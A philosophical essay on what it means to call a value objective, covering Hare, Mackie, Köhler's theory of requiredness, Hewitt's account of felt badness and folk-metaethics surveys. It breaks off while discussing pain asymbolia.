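# What it means to call a value objective: felt, intrinsic, communal, physical and mind-independent value

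## What calling a value objective can mean

When someone says that a patient's pain is "objectively bad", they can mean several different things. A nurse may mean that the pain is severe and the patient is not exaggerating. A relative may mean that any fair-minded person would agree that it is bad. A philosopher may mean that the pain would be bad even if the patient and everyone around her stopped minding it, or that the badness lies in the pain itself and not in the sleep she loses. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If the pain is severe and everyone agrees that it is bad, but it is bad only because she hates it, then the nurse and the relative are right, and the philosopher who thinks it would still be bad if nobody minded it is wrong.

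### Value, attitudes and moral realism

Value is the goodness or badness of a thing, such as a friendship or a toothache. It is not limited to morality, since an earthquake can be bad even though nobody did wrong. An attitude is a stance for or against something, such as wanting a holiday or dreading an exam. A judgement is the verdict that a thing is good or bad, and it sometimes conflicts with the person's own attitudes. A smoker may enjoy every cigarette and still think smoking is bad for him.

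Theories of value disagree about whether attitudes make things valuable. In *Objectivity/Subjectivity of Values*, Raibley says that the goodness of knowledge is objective if knowledge is good whether or not people want it or would want it, while the wrongness of stealing is subjective if stealing is wrong because certain people disapprove of it or would. On a subjective theory, a card game is good for the players because they want to play or enjoy playing. On an objective theory, an evening with friends may be good for a man who would rather have stayed at home.

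Purely subjective and purely objective theories each face a difficult case. Someone who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass, and counts them happily, does not seem to be living well, though a purely subjective theory implies that he is. But if a man enjoys nothing and gets nothing he wanted, it is hard to call his life good for him, however much knowledge it contains. Raibley grants for this reason that there is some truth in subjective theories, and many objective theories leave room for enjoyment.

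Moral realism holds that right and wrong are objective. Suppose a boy promises to feed a neighbour's cat and doesn't bother. A realist holds that he did wrong, and would have done wrong even if he, his parents and the neighbour all saw nothing wrong with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* calls this the robust form of the view. A minimal form holds only that moral judgements are attempts to state what is true and that some succeed, and leaves open what makes them true.

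### Why a headache needs a mind and may still be bad regardless of opinion

Many authors call the objective side of this dispute "mind-independence", which is misleading because a thing can depend on minds in one way but not another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, creatures with minds design and build every car, but a parked car stays in the street when nobody is thinking about it. In *Defending Moral Mind-Independence*, the term means only that judging an act wrong does not make it wrong. Taken strictly, it suggests that a value could exist in a world with no minds. Raibley reads the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore as holding this stronger view.

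A headache illustrates the difference between independence from minds and independence from attitudes. Its badness cannot be mind-independent in the strict sense, because there is no headache without a mind. But it may be bad whatever the person who has it thinks of it. She may have persuaded herself that suffering improves the character, and her head may still hurt badly. Rossi and Tappolet, in *The Evolutionary Debunker Meets Sentimental Realism*, present the badness of pain as an example of what a realist takes to hold independently of what people think or feel about it. Pain is itself a feeling, so the dispute is over whether its badness depends on some further feeling towards it.

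Hewitt (2008), in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, calls a theory realist if facts independent of people's value judgements make those judgements true or false. She counts attitudes that show only in behaviour as judgements too. Her definition allows these facts to be about minds. In a later book, under the name Sharon Rawlette, she avoids the term "mind-independence" because the moral facts she believes in depend heavily on who is in pleasure or pain. Stowell (2025), in *Objectivity vs Subjectivity*, quotes this passage and adds an everyday example. Whether Bob liked the film depends on Bob's mind, but Alice can still be wrong about it, for instance if Bob lied to her.

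The same point suggests that a subjective theory is one that makes value depend on attitudes in particular, rather than on psychological states in general. The philosopher David Brink proposed something close to the broader definition, on which value consists in, or depends importantly on, psychological states. Raibley objects that this definition would count a theory as subjective if its only goods were knowledge and the appreciation of beauty, since knowing and appreciating are states of mind, even though people don't have that sort of theory in mind when they use the word.

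Pleasure is harder to classify. The theory that only pleasure is good is objective if pleasure is a kind of sensation and is good for a person whether or not she wants it, but the theory looks subjective if pleasure is just the attitude of enjoying something. The headache raises the same difficulty. Perhaps it is bad only because the person who has it wants it to stop, in which case its badness depends on an attitude after all.

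Attitude-independent value is value that a thing has whatever attitudes anyone, actual or idealised, takes towards it. Many authors say "stance-independent" instead. Terence Cuneo calls a fact stance-independent, roughly, if a full metaphysical account of it mentions no stance, whether actual or counterfactual. The word "counterfactual" rules out value that depends on attitudes people don't have but would have under other conditions. For example, a man might refuse an operation that he would want if he understood his illness. On one theory, the operation is good for him because he would want it under that condition. This theory allows him to be wrong about his own good, but it still makes that good depend on an attitude.

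### Truth, agreement and impartiality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a diamond to distinguish objectivity from both truth and knowledge. Suppose it is true that the diamond consists of carbon and that it is worth $1000. It would be worth more if everyone came to think so, but it would still be carbon even if everyone came to believe it was not. The price is therefore not objective, although it is true and a jeweller can know it. Nor is there any guarantee that anyone can discover an objective fact, since all opinion about a fact may be mistaken if the fact does not depend on opinion.

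In *Objective Prescriptions*, the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare held that moral statements can be true, and be known to be true, without being purely factual. Calling an act wrong is meant to guide action, whereas a factual statement such as "The door is locked" guides action only once someone adds an instruction about locked doors. Hare thought the most common mistake of people who want morality to be objective was treating "objective" as another word for "factual".

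Agreement is no better a sign of objectivity. Hare imagines two societies that disagree about whether to make the cake bigger or divide it equally, when they cannot do both. If each treats its own shared convictions as data, each will conclude that the moral facts support its view, but these supposed facts will differ because the two societies brought people up differently. Impartiality is also distinct from objectivity. A referee may apply the offside rule evenly to both teams, even though the rule exists only because the people who run football adopted it. A mother may praise her son's drawing out of partiality, but the drawing may still be good.

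A standard can be objective without being the same for everybody. Someone could believe that people of different castes have different duties, and that this is simply how the universe is. They would be both a relativist and a realist about duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many studies meant to measure how far ordinary people think morality is objective seem to have measured instead how far they think it is the same for everyone.

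### Two tests for tracking

An agent tracks value if its judgements follow the value and not merely the agent's own attitudes. As a test, its judgement should change if the value fact changes while its attitudes stay fixed, and should stay the same if only its attitudes change.

A thermostat's thermometer shows how this works, with temperature in the place of value. The householder sets the temperature she wants on a dial, which is the closest thing the device has to an attitude. If the room warms while the dial stays at the same setting, the reading rises. If she turns the dial from 18 to 24 degrees, the reading doesn't change until the heating has had time to act. The device passes both tests. If an electrician had mistakenly wired the display to the dial, it would show the temperature she wanted. On most days nobody would notice, because working heating would keep the room close to that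 temperature.

Suppose Ruth calls whatever she likes good, and she likes the local school, mainly for its choir. Assume that a school is worse if its teachers humiliate the slower pupils. If the teachers begin to do this and Ruth hears of it but likes the school as much as before, she still calls it good and fails the first test. If the teachers never change, but Ruth comes to dislike the school after quarrelling with its head at a party, she calls it bad and fails the second test.

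Ruth may still be right most of the time. If she happens to like only good schools, her verdicts on the schools she likes are all true, much as the miswired display is right whenever the heating works. Correct verdicts are therefore weak evidence that someone is tracking value, unless they include cases where what is good differs from what that person likes.

Neither test is enough on its own. A thermometer painted on the wall passes the second test but fails the first, as does a person who memorised a list of good things and never looks at them. A display that responded partly to the room and partly to the dial would pass the first test but fail the second, and many human judgements are probably like that.

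The first test is limited because nobody can change a thing's value without changing something else about it. The tester has to change the thing itself, here the teachers' conduct, and must already have a view about which changes matter. The tests also assume that value and attitude can vary independently. If being good for Ruth just is being liked by Ruth, nobody can change one and hold the other fixed. Her verdicts then follow the value perfectly because they follow her liking, so the tests lose the contrast they rely on.

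### Four questions to put to any claim of objectivity

The tests concern the agent. To find out what kind of objectivity someone is claiming for the value itself, it helps to ask four questions:

1. Does the value survive a change in the agent's attitudes?
2. Could a whole community be wrong about it?
3. Could it exist without minds?
4. Does it depend only on the thing itself?

The diamond shows that the answer can be yes to some of these questions and no to others. Its market value can stay the same when its owner tires of it. But the community that sets the price could not be wrong about it in the way it could be wrong about whether the stone is made of carbon. Without minds there would be no price, and the price depends on buyers and the supply of other diamonds as well as on this stone. For the fact that the stone is made of carbon, the answer to all four questions is yes. The question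 about the thing itself is listed separately because, as Moore warned, people often say "objective" when they mean "intrinsic".

### Hare's complaint

Hare thought philosophers would do better without the terms "objective" and "subjective". In his essay "Nothing Matters", in a passage Hewitt quotes, he wrote that they "have introduced nothing but confusion into moral philosophy". He added that he did not understand what "the objectivity of values" meant and had not met anyone who did.

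In *Inventing Right and Wrong*, J. L. Mackie reports Hare's arguments that it makes no important difference whether values are objective. When two people disagree about whether an act is wrong, the objectivist insists that one of them must be mistaken. But for Hare, calling the judgement "it is wrong" mistaken is merely denying that the act is wrong, and a subjectivist who takes a side also has to deny one of the two judgements. Hare then compares a world that has objective values built into its fabric with one from which those values have been removed. People in the second world go on caring about exactly the same things as before, and Hare could see no difference that mattered between the two.

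Comparing the two worlds applies the first tracking test to all values at once, by removing the values and holding the attitudes fixed. If nobody's concerns or judgements would change, that is a reason to think that the people in the first world were not tracking its values, but not yet a reason to think that there was nothing to track. If a thermometer gave the same reading in a hot room and a cold one, that would not show that "temperature" has no meaning. Hare could fairly reply that heat also melts butter, and ask what value does. A theory of objective value needs an answer to that question, but Hare can ask it only because he understands what the theory claims.

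Hare's point about disagreement holds as long as both sides talk only about actual cases. It weakens when we ask whether a headache would still be bad if everyone, including the person who has it, stopped minding it. It would not be if dislike is what makes it bad, but it would be if its badness does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Two people can therefore agree about every actual headache and still disagree about this one. So the confusion Hare complained of is real, and the way to clear it up is to say which claim is meant. Marietta (1997), who is not a subjectivist, would go further. In *The concept of objective value*, he would replace talk of objective value with a description of the value, since calling a value objective does not give the grounds for commending it. Hare might not have minded this sort of answer, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard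 Mervyn Hare*, he had faith that apparent disagreements can usually be resolved once the confusions are cleared up.

Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes rather than report facts, but an expressivist can still say that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. She is expressing her disapproval of cruelty in that imagined world too. Neil Sinclair defended a view along these lines, and *Defending Moral Mind-Independence* argues that his defence does not fully succeed. While that remains in dispute, we can't tell realists from their opponents by whether they say "it would be wrong whatever anyone thought". We also have to ask whether anything outside the whole set of people's value judgements makes the statement true. Hewitt thinks the answer matters in practice, because believing in an independent standard pushes against a person's bias towards herself in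 a way that disbelief does not. That is partly a claim about psychology, and an expressivist who works hard at being fair would be some evidence against it.

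## Value that appears to belong to the object

Some skiers come home after many hours in a sharp frost, and the cook brings in hot, brown, fatty meat that looks extremely appetising. They eat too much of it, too quickly. When the cook later serves the same kind of meat to latecomers, the first party can hardly bear to stay near it. The skiers have lost their hunger, but they notice the change as one in the meat, which now looks repulsive.

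Köhler (1938), in *An Analysis of Requiredness*, used this example to show that a value can appear in a thing even when it comes from the person looking at it. Wolfgang Köhler helped found Gestalt psychology, which held that people experience organised wholes, such as melodies, rather than separate sensations. His lectures on his theory of value at Harvard in 1934–35 became the book *The Place of Value in a World of Facts*. "Requiredness" is his word for the way one thing can seem to call for another or rule it out, as an unfinished tune seems to call for its last note. He thought logic and ethics involve it as much as music does.

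A value has phenomenal objectivity if the person experiences it as a quality of the object and not of themselves. The deliciousness of the meat is phenomenally objective in this sense, but a hunger pang is not, because the skier feels the pang as his own.

### Perry's theory of interest

Köhler developed his account in reply to the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, who held that a thing acquires value when someone takes an interest in it, whether favorable or unfavorable. On this view, an old key in a drawer has no value until a collector wants it or its owner needs to open the cellar.

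Köhler noticed that this could mean two things. Calling the key valuable may only be another way of saying that somebody wants it, in which case the wanting adds nothing to the key as it appears. Or the interest may give the key a new quality, which Köhler compared to the way strong sunlight warms a stone. The warmth comes from the sun, but it is a property of the stone and not a relation between the stone and the sun. Köhler thought Perry's remarks mostly pointed to the first reading.

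The example of the skiers is a problem for anyone who accepts only that reading. If "appetising" meant only "I want it", losing one's hunger would not change how the meat looks. Perry accepted that feeling colours its object, and that ordinary speech turns the names of feelings into adjectives for things. But he thought the colour did not belong in the object.

### How an interest reaches its object

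Köhler's description starts from the "phenomenal field", which is everything as it appears to a person at a given moment. The skier's field contains the table, the meat and the skier himself, as he feels himself to be. *Wolfgang Köhler on facts and values* (Martinelli, 2015) quotes the definition on which the account depends. Whatever appears as a part or state of the self is phenomenally subjective, and whatever appears to belong to the things around the self is, in most cases, phenomenally objective. In another sense the whole field is subjective, because it depends on processes in one person's brain. Köhler saw no conflict between these two senses. The brown of the meat also depends on the brain, but it appears to belong to the meat rather than to the person seeing it.

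Within this field an interest has a direction. Hunger points at food, whereas a coin on the table doesn't point at anything, so Köhler called interests "vectors", a word he borrowed from mathematics and physics. The skier feels the hunger as coming from himself, not from the chair next to him, and as going towards one definite thing. He finds himself hungry for that meat, without having to work out how a separate self, hunger and plate of meat are connected. Köhler took this to refute David Hume's picture of experience as a bundle of separate perceptions.

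The vector is also partial because, Köhler says, the self accepts or rejects the object in every interest. He found this remarkable, but thought familiarity keeps people from noticing it. People who insist that all facts are neutral forget that wanting is a fact and is not neutral.

An object looks different when it is the target of a vector. It moves to the centre of attention, however small it is. Köhler mentions dreams in which the dreamer pursues a goal whose image gradually fades until it is a mere something, which still appears as the goal. He explains such qualities by comparing them with those of notes in a melody. In a melody in A minor, A is the tonic, the note on which the melody can come to rest, and it has this restful character only because of its place in the melody. In the same way, the meat looks delicious because of its place in a whole that includes a hungry man, and it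 loses that look when the whole breaks up.

### Three explanations of value in things

Köhler thought that nearly everyone finds values in things and would be indignant if told that those values were only in the person who feels them. A young man in love would object to hearing that the woman has only neutral qualities and that her "charm" is another word for his being in love. Someone who hates socialists thinks that they are bad people, and will not agree that they would be neutral objects if he stopped hating them. Köhler believed that this is why political arguments are so bitter. Persuasion would be much easier if each side took the badness to be its own act of valuing. Instead, each side sees the badness in the object itself and concludes that an opponent who can't see it must be blind or stubborn.

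Köhler considered three explanations. One is that some things have qualities such as charm, just as they have shapes. Physicists find no charm in objects, but Köhler pointed out that they find no minor key in a physical series of tones either, although everyone who isn't tone-deaf can hear when music is minor. The absence of charm from physics would count against this explanation only if what we see and hear had to be a copy of the physical world.

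Another explanation is that interest produces the quality, and this seems right for the skiers. Köhler recommended this explanation to followers of Perry as the way to keep their theory while admitting what people experience.

The remaining explanation is that the vector can come from something other than the self. When a policeman raises his hand, a driver feels the demand coming from the policeman. A man reading a fascinating article remembers work he must finish by next month, and he feels the task pressing on him, though he has no wish to do it. Both ends of the vector may also lie outside the self. If a pianist plays chords that establish a key and then stops on the leading note, just below the tonic, the sequence sounds incomplete. The tonic would sound right next, and most other notes would sound wrong. Similarly, a tie can suit a jacket or clash with it.

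Listeners usually dislike a wrong chord, but Köhler argued that its wrongness is not just their dislike. He compared the chord to a bad argument in a book. A reader who spots the mistake may be annoyed, but the annoyance is a reaction to the error and does not make the argument invalid. The comparison is helpful but assumes a good deal, because an argument can be invalid even if it looks valid to every reader, and it is not obvious that a chord could be wrong while sounding right to every listener.

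Martinelli presents Köhler as reversing Perry's theory, so that people take an interest in things because the things are valuable. This reading fits the example of the chords better than that of the meat. In his chapter, Köhler granted that Perry's theory may be right within limits, but objected to treating one case as the whole of value.

### The attention test

Perry argued that value-qualities, such as charm and repulsiveness, belong to the self. However hard we try, we cannot locate the red of an object in ourselves, so red is a quality of the object. But if we attend hard enough to charm and repulsiveness, they separate from the object and tend to attach to the self. A skier who carefully examined the delicious look of his dinner would find a brown object and his own hunger.

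Köhler accepted that analysing an experience can change or destroy it, but denied that this proves the original experience was an illusion. Someone who listens analytically to a rich single sound may begin to hear a separate overtone in it. Köhler held that the listener has then replaced one genuine experience with another. Similarly, a person who examines a happy feeling to find out what it is really like will probably destroy it. Colours resist such analysis better than charm does, but in his view this shows only that they are tougher. He remarked that china is as real as steel, even though a hammer breaks china and leaves a steel bar whole.

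He added that Perry's own theory predicts the result. If interest gives the meat its look, the look should fade when a skier replaces his interest with cold scrutiny. The fading therefore cannot show that the quality was never in the object as the skier experienced it.

Köhler also argued that the qualities do not resemble the feelings they are supposed to be. If a woman's charm were a man's misplaced longing for her, it should resemble that longing, but it is nothing like it. A face may look brutally stupid, but the viewer's contempt does not resemble stupidity. Even when interest clearly produces the quality, as when a thing becomes a goal because someone strives for it, being a goal is unlike striving. He concluded that qualities belong where we find them, whatever produced them.

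This means the attention test cannot show how things looked before we attended to them. It is weaker evidence that attention never corrects us. A listener who picks out an overtone changes his experience, but he also learns something true about the sound, which did contain that overtone. In the same way, a skier who looks hard at his dinner may learn that it looked as it did because he was hungry.

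### The limits Köhler set

Köhler said in a note that the young man may be entirely alone in finding the woman charming. All that matters is whether, in the young man's experience, the charm is a property of her. Objectivity in this sense means neither general validity nor physical existence. Köhler did go on to look for requiredness in physical nature, but his analysis of experience doesn't depend on that search.

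He also saw no difficulty in historical change. A few hundred years ago, he wrote, a piece of music had to finish on a major chord, but listeners later came to accept minor endings. He reasoned that if people's interests can vary, requiredness in objects can vary too. He did not offer his observations as an adequate foundation for ethics. Demands often conflict, as when the same reader feels the demands of both the article and the overdue work, and he admitted that nothing in the chapter settles which should take priority.

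In *Requiredness*, De Monticelli draws from the same material the bolder conclusion that things and facts have value-qualities much as they have colours. A melody is more than its notes, because it survives a move to another register in which every note is different. Being well or badly finished is a quality of the whole melody. She concludes that some facts are not neutral, and that values have a place among them.

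The argument shows that rightness need not belong to any single note, but not that it is independent of listeners, because a whole can have features that depend on who hears it. For example, one generation found the minor ending unacceptable as a conclusion, while another accepted the same chords.

### Mackie on projection

J. L. Mackie gave a more skeptical account of similar appearances in *Inventing Right and Wrong*, published almost forty years after Köhler's book. He thought people tend to read their feelings into the things that arouse them. Someone who feels disgust at a fungus may come to think of foulness as a quality the fungus has in itself. Mackie thought something similar happens with moral attitudes, and that this helps explain why people believe in objective values. He had other arguments for rejecting such values.

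Köhler had faced an earlier form of this charge under the name "pathetic fallacy". According to his critics, people learn about demands from their own case and then wrongly attribute them to policemen and unfinished work. He replied that even if people learn about demands this way, the demand now appears in the policeman. Similarly, he argued, if he bought soap in Boston and discovered that it came from France, the soap would still be in America.

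The soap example is a good answer to someone who denies that the demand appears to come from the policeman. Mackie could accept that it does, just as he accepted that the fungus seems foul. He objected to what people go on to believe. The psychology is nearly the same in Köhler's skier example and Mackie's fungus example, since in both a feeling changes how an object appears. The two men disagree mainly about whether anyone has made a mistake.

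Part of this disagreement can be tested by changing a person's present interest, leaving the object alone, and seeing whether the quality changes. The meat looks different when the interest changes, so interest is at least part of the cause. If a wrong chord still sounds wrong to a listener who no longer cares how the piece ends, his present interest is not the cause. A defender of Mackie could still attribute this to the listener's upbringing, and testing that would require comparing people who grew up with different music.

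The other part depends on what people believe about the quality they see. A skier who, once full, said that the meat had been disgusting all along would be making the sort of error that Mackie described. Most people would say instead that they had eaten too much, which suggests that they never thought the deliciousness was independent of their hunger. But the man who hates socialists would probably insist that they would be just as bad if he liked them. So Mackie's diagnosis may fit morality and politics but not food, and whether it does depends on what ordinary people think about moral value.

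### What people say when asked

Several philosophers have argued for moral realism from ordinary experience. They reason that if morality seems to people to be a matter of objective fact, we have some reason to think it is, unless there is evidence against it. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, list Mackie among the opponents of realism who accepted that this puts them at an initial disadvantage. Psychologists have since tried to find out whether people do think of morality this way.

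Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, began by asking 50 Princeton undergraduates to rate how far they agreed with 26 statements and to mark each one as true, false or an opinion. Some statements were ethical, such as that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad. Others were about facts, social conventions or taste, such as that Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton. They then picked five statements that each student felt strongly about, two of them ethical, and told the student that somebody else disagreed. The student could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither was mistaken, or that the student might be. Goodwin and Darley counted a belief as fully objective if the student had marked the statement true or false and also thought that someone must be mistaken.

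By this measure the students treated ethical statements as clearly more objective than conventions and tastes, and almost as objective as scientific facts. The separate answers are weaker evidence that they saw ethics as objective. Pölzler (2016), in *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, points out that 62 per cent of the first-stage answers about ethical statements were "an opinion or attitude". In a second experiment, 47 per cent of answers were that there was no correct answer as to whether the statement was true. But when the students faced someone who disagreed, about 70 per cent of the answers implied that one side was wrong. Individuals also varied from issue to issue. Many marked the statement about the bank robbery as true, but not the statements about abortion or assisted suicide.

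In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues reported six studies that varied who was disagreeing. Participants gave objectivist answers about people from their own culture, and more relativist answers as the cultures or ways of life became more different. Joshua Knobe, a member of the team, had set out the idea behind the studies in the National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010), suggesting that people move towards relativism as they open their minds to other perspectives.

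Participants may instead have doubted whether such an unfamiliar judge had understood the act. In *Folk moral objectivism*, Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) changed the design and, in one study, varied the alien party's capacity to understand a harmful action. They found high rates of objectivism. One of the researchers was Goodwin, who is on one side of the dispute, but the test does show that relativist answers about strange cultures need not express relativism.

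Pölzler and Wright took more care than the other researchers discussed here to make sure that participants understood the questions. They surveyed 172 people, 98 from an online work platform and 74 from an American college, and kept 117 after checks on attention and comprehension. They first explained the difference between judging an act and describing what morality is. Some tasks were about morality in general. One of these asked whether moral facts are more like discoveries, divine commands, inventions or illusions. Other tasks were about particular statements, such as that men who violently punish their children are cruel. Participants gave anti-realist answers 77 per cent of the time in the general tasks and 89 per cent in the particular ones. Fifty-nine people were consistently anti-realist, and nobody was consistently realist. The most popular views were that moral truth depends on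 one's culture or on oneself, and many people mixed the two.

These figures probably exaggerate how anti-realist people are. Pölzler and Wright dropped almost a third of their sample, and those who remained had received a short course in the subject. The statements did not include murder or rape, which might have drawn more realist answers. Most tasks also offered four anti-realist options and only two realist ones. This format does not force anti-realist answers, though, since people mostly gave realist answers about science in a separate study with the same sort of disagreement task. Defenders of realism can add that people arguing about cruelty may make different assumptions from the ones they report after a philosophy lesson. Pölzler and Wright reply that nobody has yet given much evidence of such a hidden realism.

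### Why disagreement is a poor measure of objectivity

To find out whether people think value is objective, most of these studies ask them whether one of two people who disagree must be mistaken. The answer doesn't reliably show this, because people with quite different views can give the same answer, and the same person can answer differently when only the disputants change. The table shows the answers Pölzler and Wright would expect. The last column assumes that each person agrees with the majority of their own culture.

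| View of moral truth | Two people from one culture | Two people from different cultures |
|---|---|---|
| It holds whatever anyone thinks | One is wrong | One is wrong |
| Each culture's majority fixes it | One is wrong | Both are right |
| Each individual fixes it | Both are right | Both are right |
| There is none, though moral statements claim it | Both are wrong | Both are wrong |
| Moral statements only express feelings | Neither is right or wrong | Neither is right or wrong |

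Two students at the same university presumably share a culture. When one says that the other must be mistaken, she may be a realist, or she may think that their culture settles the matter and that the other student has misread it. Pölzler and Wright could tell these views apart because they followed up each such answer with a dispute between cultures. If they had counted every "one is wrong" answer about two people from the same culture as realist, the realist share in the particular tasks would have been 40 per cent instead of 11.

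There are other ways to misread the answer. Some people may call the other person mistaken because they feel certain or want to condemn what that person defends. Others may be reporting what most people think. Beebe notes that Goodwin and Darley later found that participants rated a moral statement as more objective when they believed more people agreed with it. Goodwin and Darley also pointed out that a rule can apply to every culture without being objective. Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo conclude in *Exploring Metaethical Commitments* that judgements vary considerably with the moral claim and with the measure, especially with whether the disputants are alike. Moss et al. (2025) likewise describe the evidence as suggesting that people treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative.

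None of this tests Köhler's claim, because the young man in love can see the charm in the woman and still grant that his brother, who sees none, has made no mistake. Goodwin and Darley's students treated taste as much less objective than ethics, yet a listener hears the beauty in the singer's voice. To test phenomenal objectivity, a psychologist would have to ask people where a quality appears to be, perhaps after making them hungry or bored. The surveys bear more directly on Mackie's view. If most people think that moral truth depends on themselves or their culture, then the belief he attributed to projection is less common than he supposed.

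### What an agent could get wrong

A value in Köhler's sense may or may not survive a change in the agent's attitudes. The meat stops being delicious once the hunger is gone. But a chord may still sound wrong to a listener who has lost interest in the piece, and a task can feel pressing to someone who doesn't want to do it.

A whole community could be wrong about how things appear to its members only by misdescribing their experience. If minor endings sounded unacceptable to everybody in an earlier century, they had that quality in everybody's experience, and later listeners who accepted them did not correct an error. Such a value could not exist without minds, because there would be no experience for it to appear in. It also depends on more than the object itself. The value the meat appears to have depends on the skier's hunger, and a tie that goes with one suit may clash with another.

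The tests for tracking give different results for the chords and the meat. With the chords, we can change the last note while the listener's mood stays the same, or put her in a bad mood and play the same notes, and see whether her verdict changes. If she calls the ending wrong only when the chord sounds wrong, and not whenever she is cross, she is tracking something. With the meat, the value and the attitude are much harder to change separately, because hunger is part of what makes the meat look delicious. The skier who calls it delicious is reporting its look accurately, but his report changes with his appetite.

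Even he can make mistakes. While still hungry, he may ask the cook to save him a third helping and be wrong about how appetizing it will look in an hour. He may assume that the meat looks delicious to a guest who ate on the train. He may also miss something about the setting that would change what the object seems to require. De Monticelli describes finding a table and two chairs in a small Berlin park, with one chair lying upside down. She felt that it needed to be set upright and tried to turn it over, but could not, because the furniture was a memorial to the victims of Nazi persecution and the artist had meant the chair to lie there.

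## Value that is felt in experience

In her dissertation and her later book, *The feeling of value* (2016), Hewitt holds that only experiences are good or bad in themselves, and that everything else is good or bad because of the experiences it produces. She would say that Köhler's overfed skier is wrong to place the badness in the repulsive-looking meat, because the bad thing is the feeling he has while he sits near it.

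The theory also explains why people think they find value in things. A boy who finds olives disgusting may come to like them years later, even if they taste as salty and bitter as before. Hewitt takes changes like this to show that the disgust was a separate bad feeling, not part of the taste. Because the feeling came whenever the boy tasted an olive, he took the badness to be in the olive.

Hewitt uses feelings that aren't about anything to answer the possible objection that a bad feeling is only a way of taking something else to be bad. If that were so, and the olive were not really bad, there would be no badness left. But a person can wake up sad without knowing why, and electrically stimulating parts of the brain's temporal lobes can produce dread in patients who cannot say what they dread. The dread still feels bad, although there is no other object for the badness to belong to.

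### The argument from how pain feels

According to Hewitt, an ordinary pain has at least two parts. One is a sensation, such as burning or stabbing, which varies with the injury. The other is the unpleasantness. Patients on morphine often say that the pain is still there but that they no longer care about it, so it seems that the sensation can occur without the unpleasantness. She thinks only the unpleasantness is bad in itself, and argues as follows:

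1. Pain, grief, fear and disgust normally share a quality of felt badness, and pleasure, happiness and peacefulness share the opposite quality. Nobody can describe these qualities accurately without calling them bad and good.
2. People get their basic concepts of intrinsic badness and goodness from feeling these qualities, much as they get the concept of saltiness from tasting salt.
3. An experience with the quality of badness is therefore intrinsically bad by definition.
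4. The quality is part of how the experience feels, and no judgement about the experience makes that feeling good instead of bad.
5. The badness therefore does not depend on anyone's judgement, although it does depend on a mind.

Judgements can affect which feelings people have. Hewitt imagines two people looking at a couple with several children. One approves of large families and feels pleased, while the other disapproves and feels displeased. Their opinions explain why they feel differently, but the displeasure is a bad feeling to have regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

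Most of the controversy is about the first two steps. When people say that a headache "feels bad", they may mean only that it is unpleasant, and Hewitt would then need a further argument that unpleasant experiences are bad. She says she deliberately treats unpleasantness and badness as the same thing. She imagines a scientist who lists every quality of human experience and can describe two of them only as "good" and "bad". A critic will ask why the scientist could not call them "pleasant" and "unpleasant" instead.

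Bad experiences also may not have a quality in common. A toothache doesn't seem to feel like grief, and the philosopher Alan Fuchs found no element common to enjoying a rock band and enjoying a great wine. Hewitt replies that people tend to overlook whatever stays the same from one experience to the next. She also borrows Shelly Kagan's suggestion that pleasantness may be like volume, which can be higher or lower even in sounds as different as a violin's and a drum's.

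Hewitt finds some support in experiments by the physiologist Michel Cabanac and his colleagues. They asked people to rate the pleasantness of various combinations, such as sweet with sour or cold with tiredness. When the same people could then adjust one of the two, they tended to move towards the combinations they had rated highest. Other subjects traded the discomfort of cold against the pleasure of a video game, or pain against money, just as consistently. This shows that people can compare very different experiences on one scale, but the scale need not be a feeling. A shopper can compare the prices of shoes and a train ticket without finding any quality they share. Hewitt accepts that the experiments don't prove her claim and that people must finally settle it by examining their own experience.

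### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore's open question argument is an objection to the step that makes unpleasant experiences bad by definition. Moore said that whatever definition of "good" someone proposes, we can still sensibly ask whether the things that fit it are good. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking "Is pleasure good?" would be as pointless as asking "Are pleasant things pleasant?" But people do wonder whether pleasure is good, and some decide it isn't. Moore concluded that the two words cannot mean the same thing. Similarly, Allan Gibbard points out that someone who says "Not everything pleasant is good" may be mistaken, but he doesn't seem to be contradicting himself.

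Hewitt accepts that denying a true definition would be incoherent. She replies with two explanations of why the question about pleasure seems open when, in her view, it is not.

"Good" often means good all things considered, which includes a thing's effects. A child who likes the taste of cough medicine may drink the whole bottle. Whether the pleasant taste was good in this wider sense depends on what the medicine does to children, and nobody can work that out from the concept of pleasure. An ascetic who avoids pleasure because he thinks it leads to suffering can admit, without contradicting himself, that pleasure is good apart from its effects.

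The second part is that people confuse pleasure with what they associate with it. Someone who grew up hearing sermons against sensual pleasure may feel ashamed just hearing the word. The hardest case is a torturer who enjoys his work. Most people would call his pleasure bad, but Hewitt thinks they are responding to the victim's agony and the torturer's character. She agrees that a disposition to enjoy others' suffering is one of the worst a person can have, but she says the pleasure itself has the same good quality as the pleasure of gardening. Many people will reject that even after thinking carefully about the feeling alone.

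To remove these confusions, Hewitt suggests a more careful sentence: "All experiences with the phenomenal quality of pleasantness are intrinsically, unqualifiedly bad." She expects most readers to find it at least a little incoherent. Gibbard could answer that it expresses a view about how to live that is crazy but not necessarily contradictory. The sentence is also stronger than a fair test requires. If pleasantness is goodness, it should be just as incoherent to say that the pleasantness of a warm bath is neither good nor bad. That remark sounds odd, but it is easy to understand. Hewitt can say that some association is still misleading us, but this reply is hard to refute or confirm. It may explain why the question seems open, but it gives no independent reason to think the question is closed.

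### Patients who report pain but do not mind it

In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who could tell sharp from dull all over her body but hardly reacted, and never tried to get away, when they pricked, pinched or struck her. Doctors call the condition pain asymbolia, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, quotes a later report by Berthier and colleagues on six patients who did not pull away from painful stimuli and showed either no emotion or the wrong one. The patients seemed unconcerned about their condition and unable to learn to protect themselves, and five did not react to verbal threats either.

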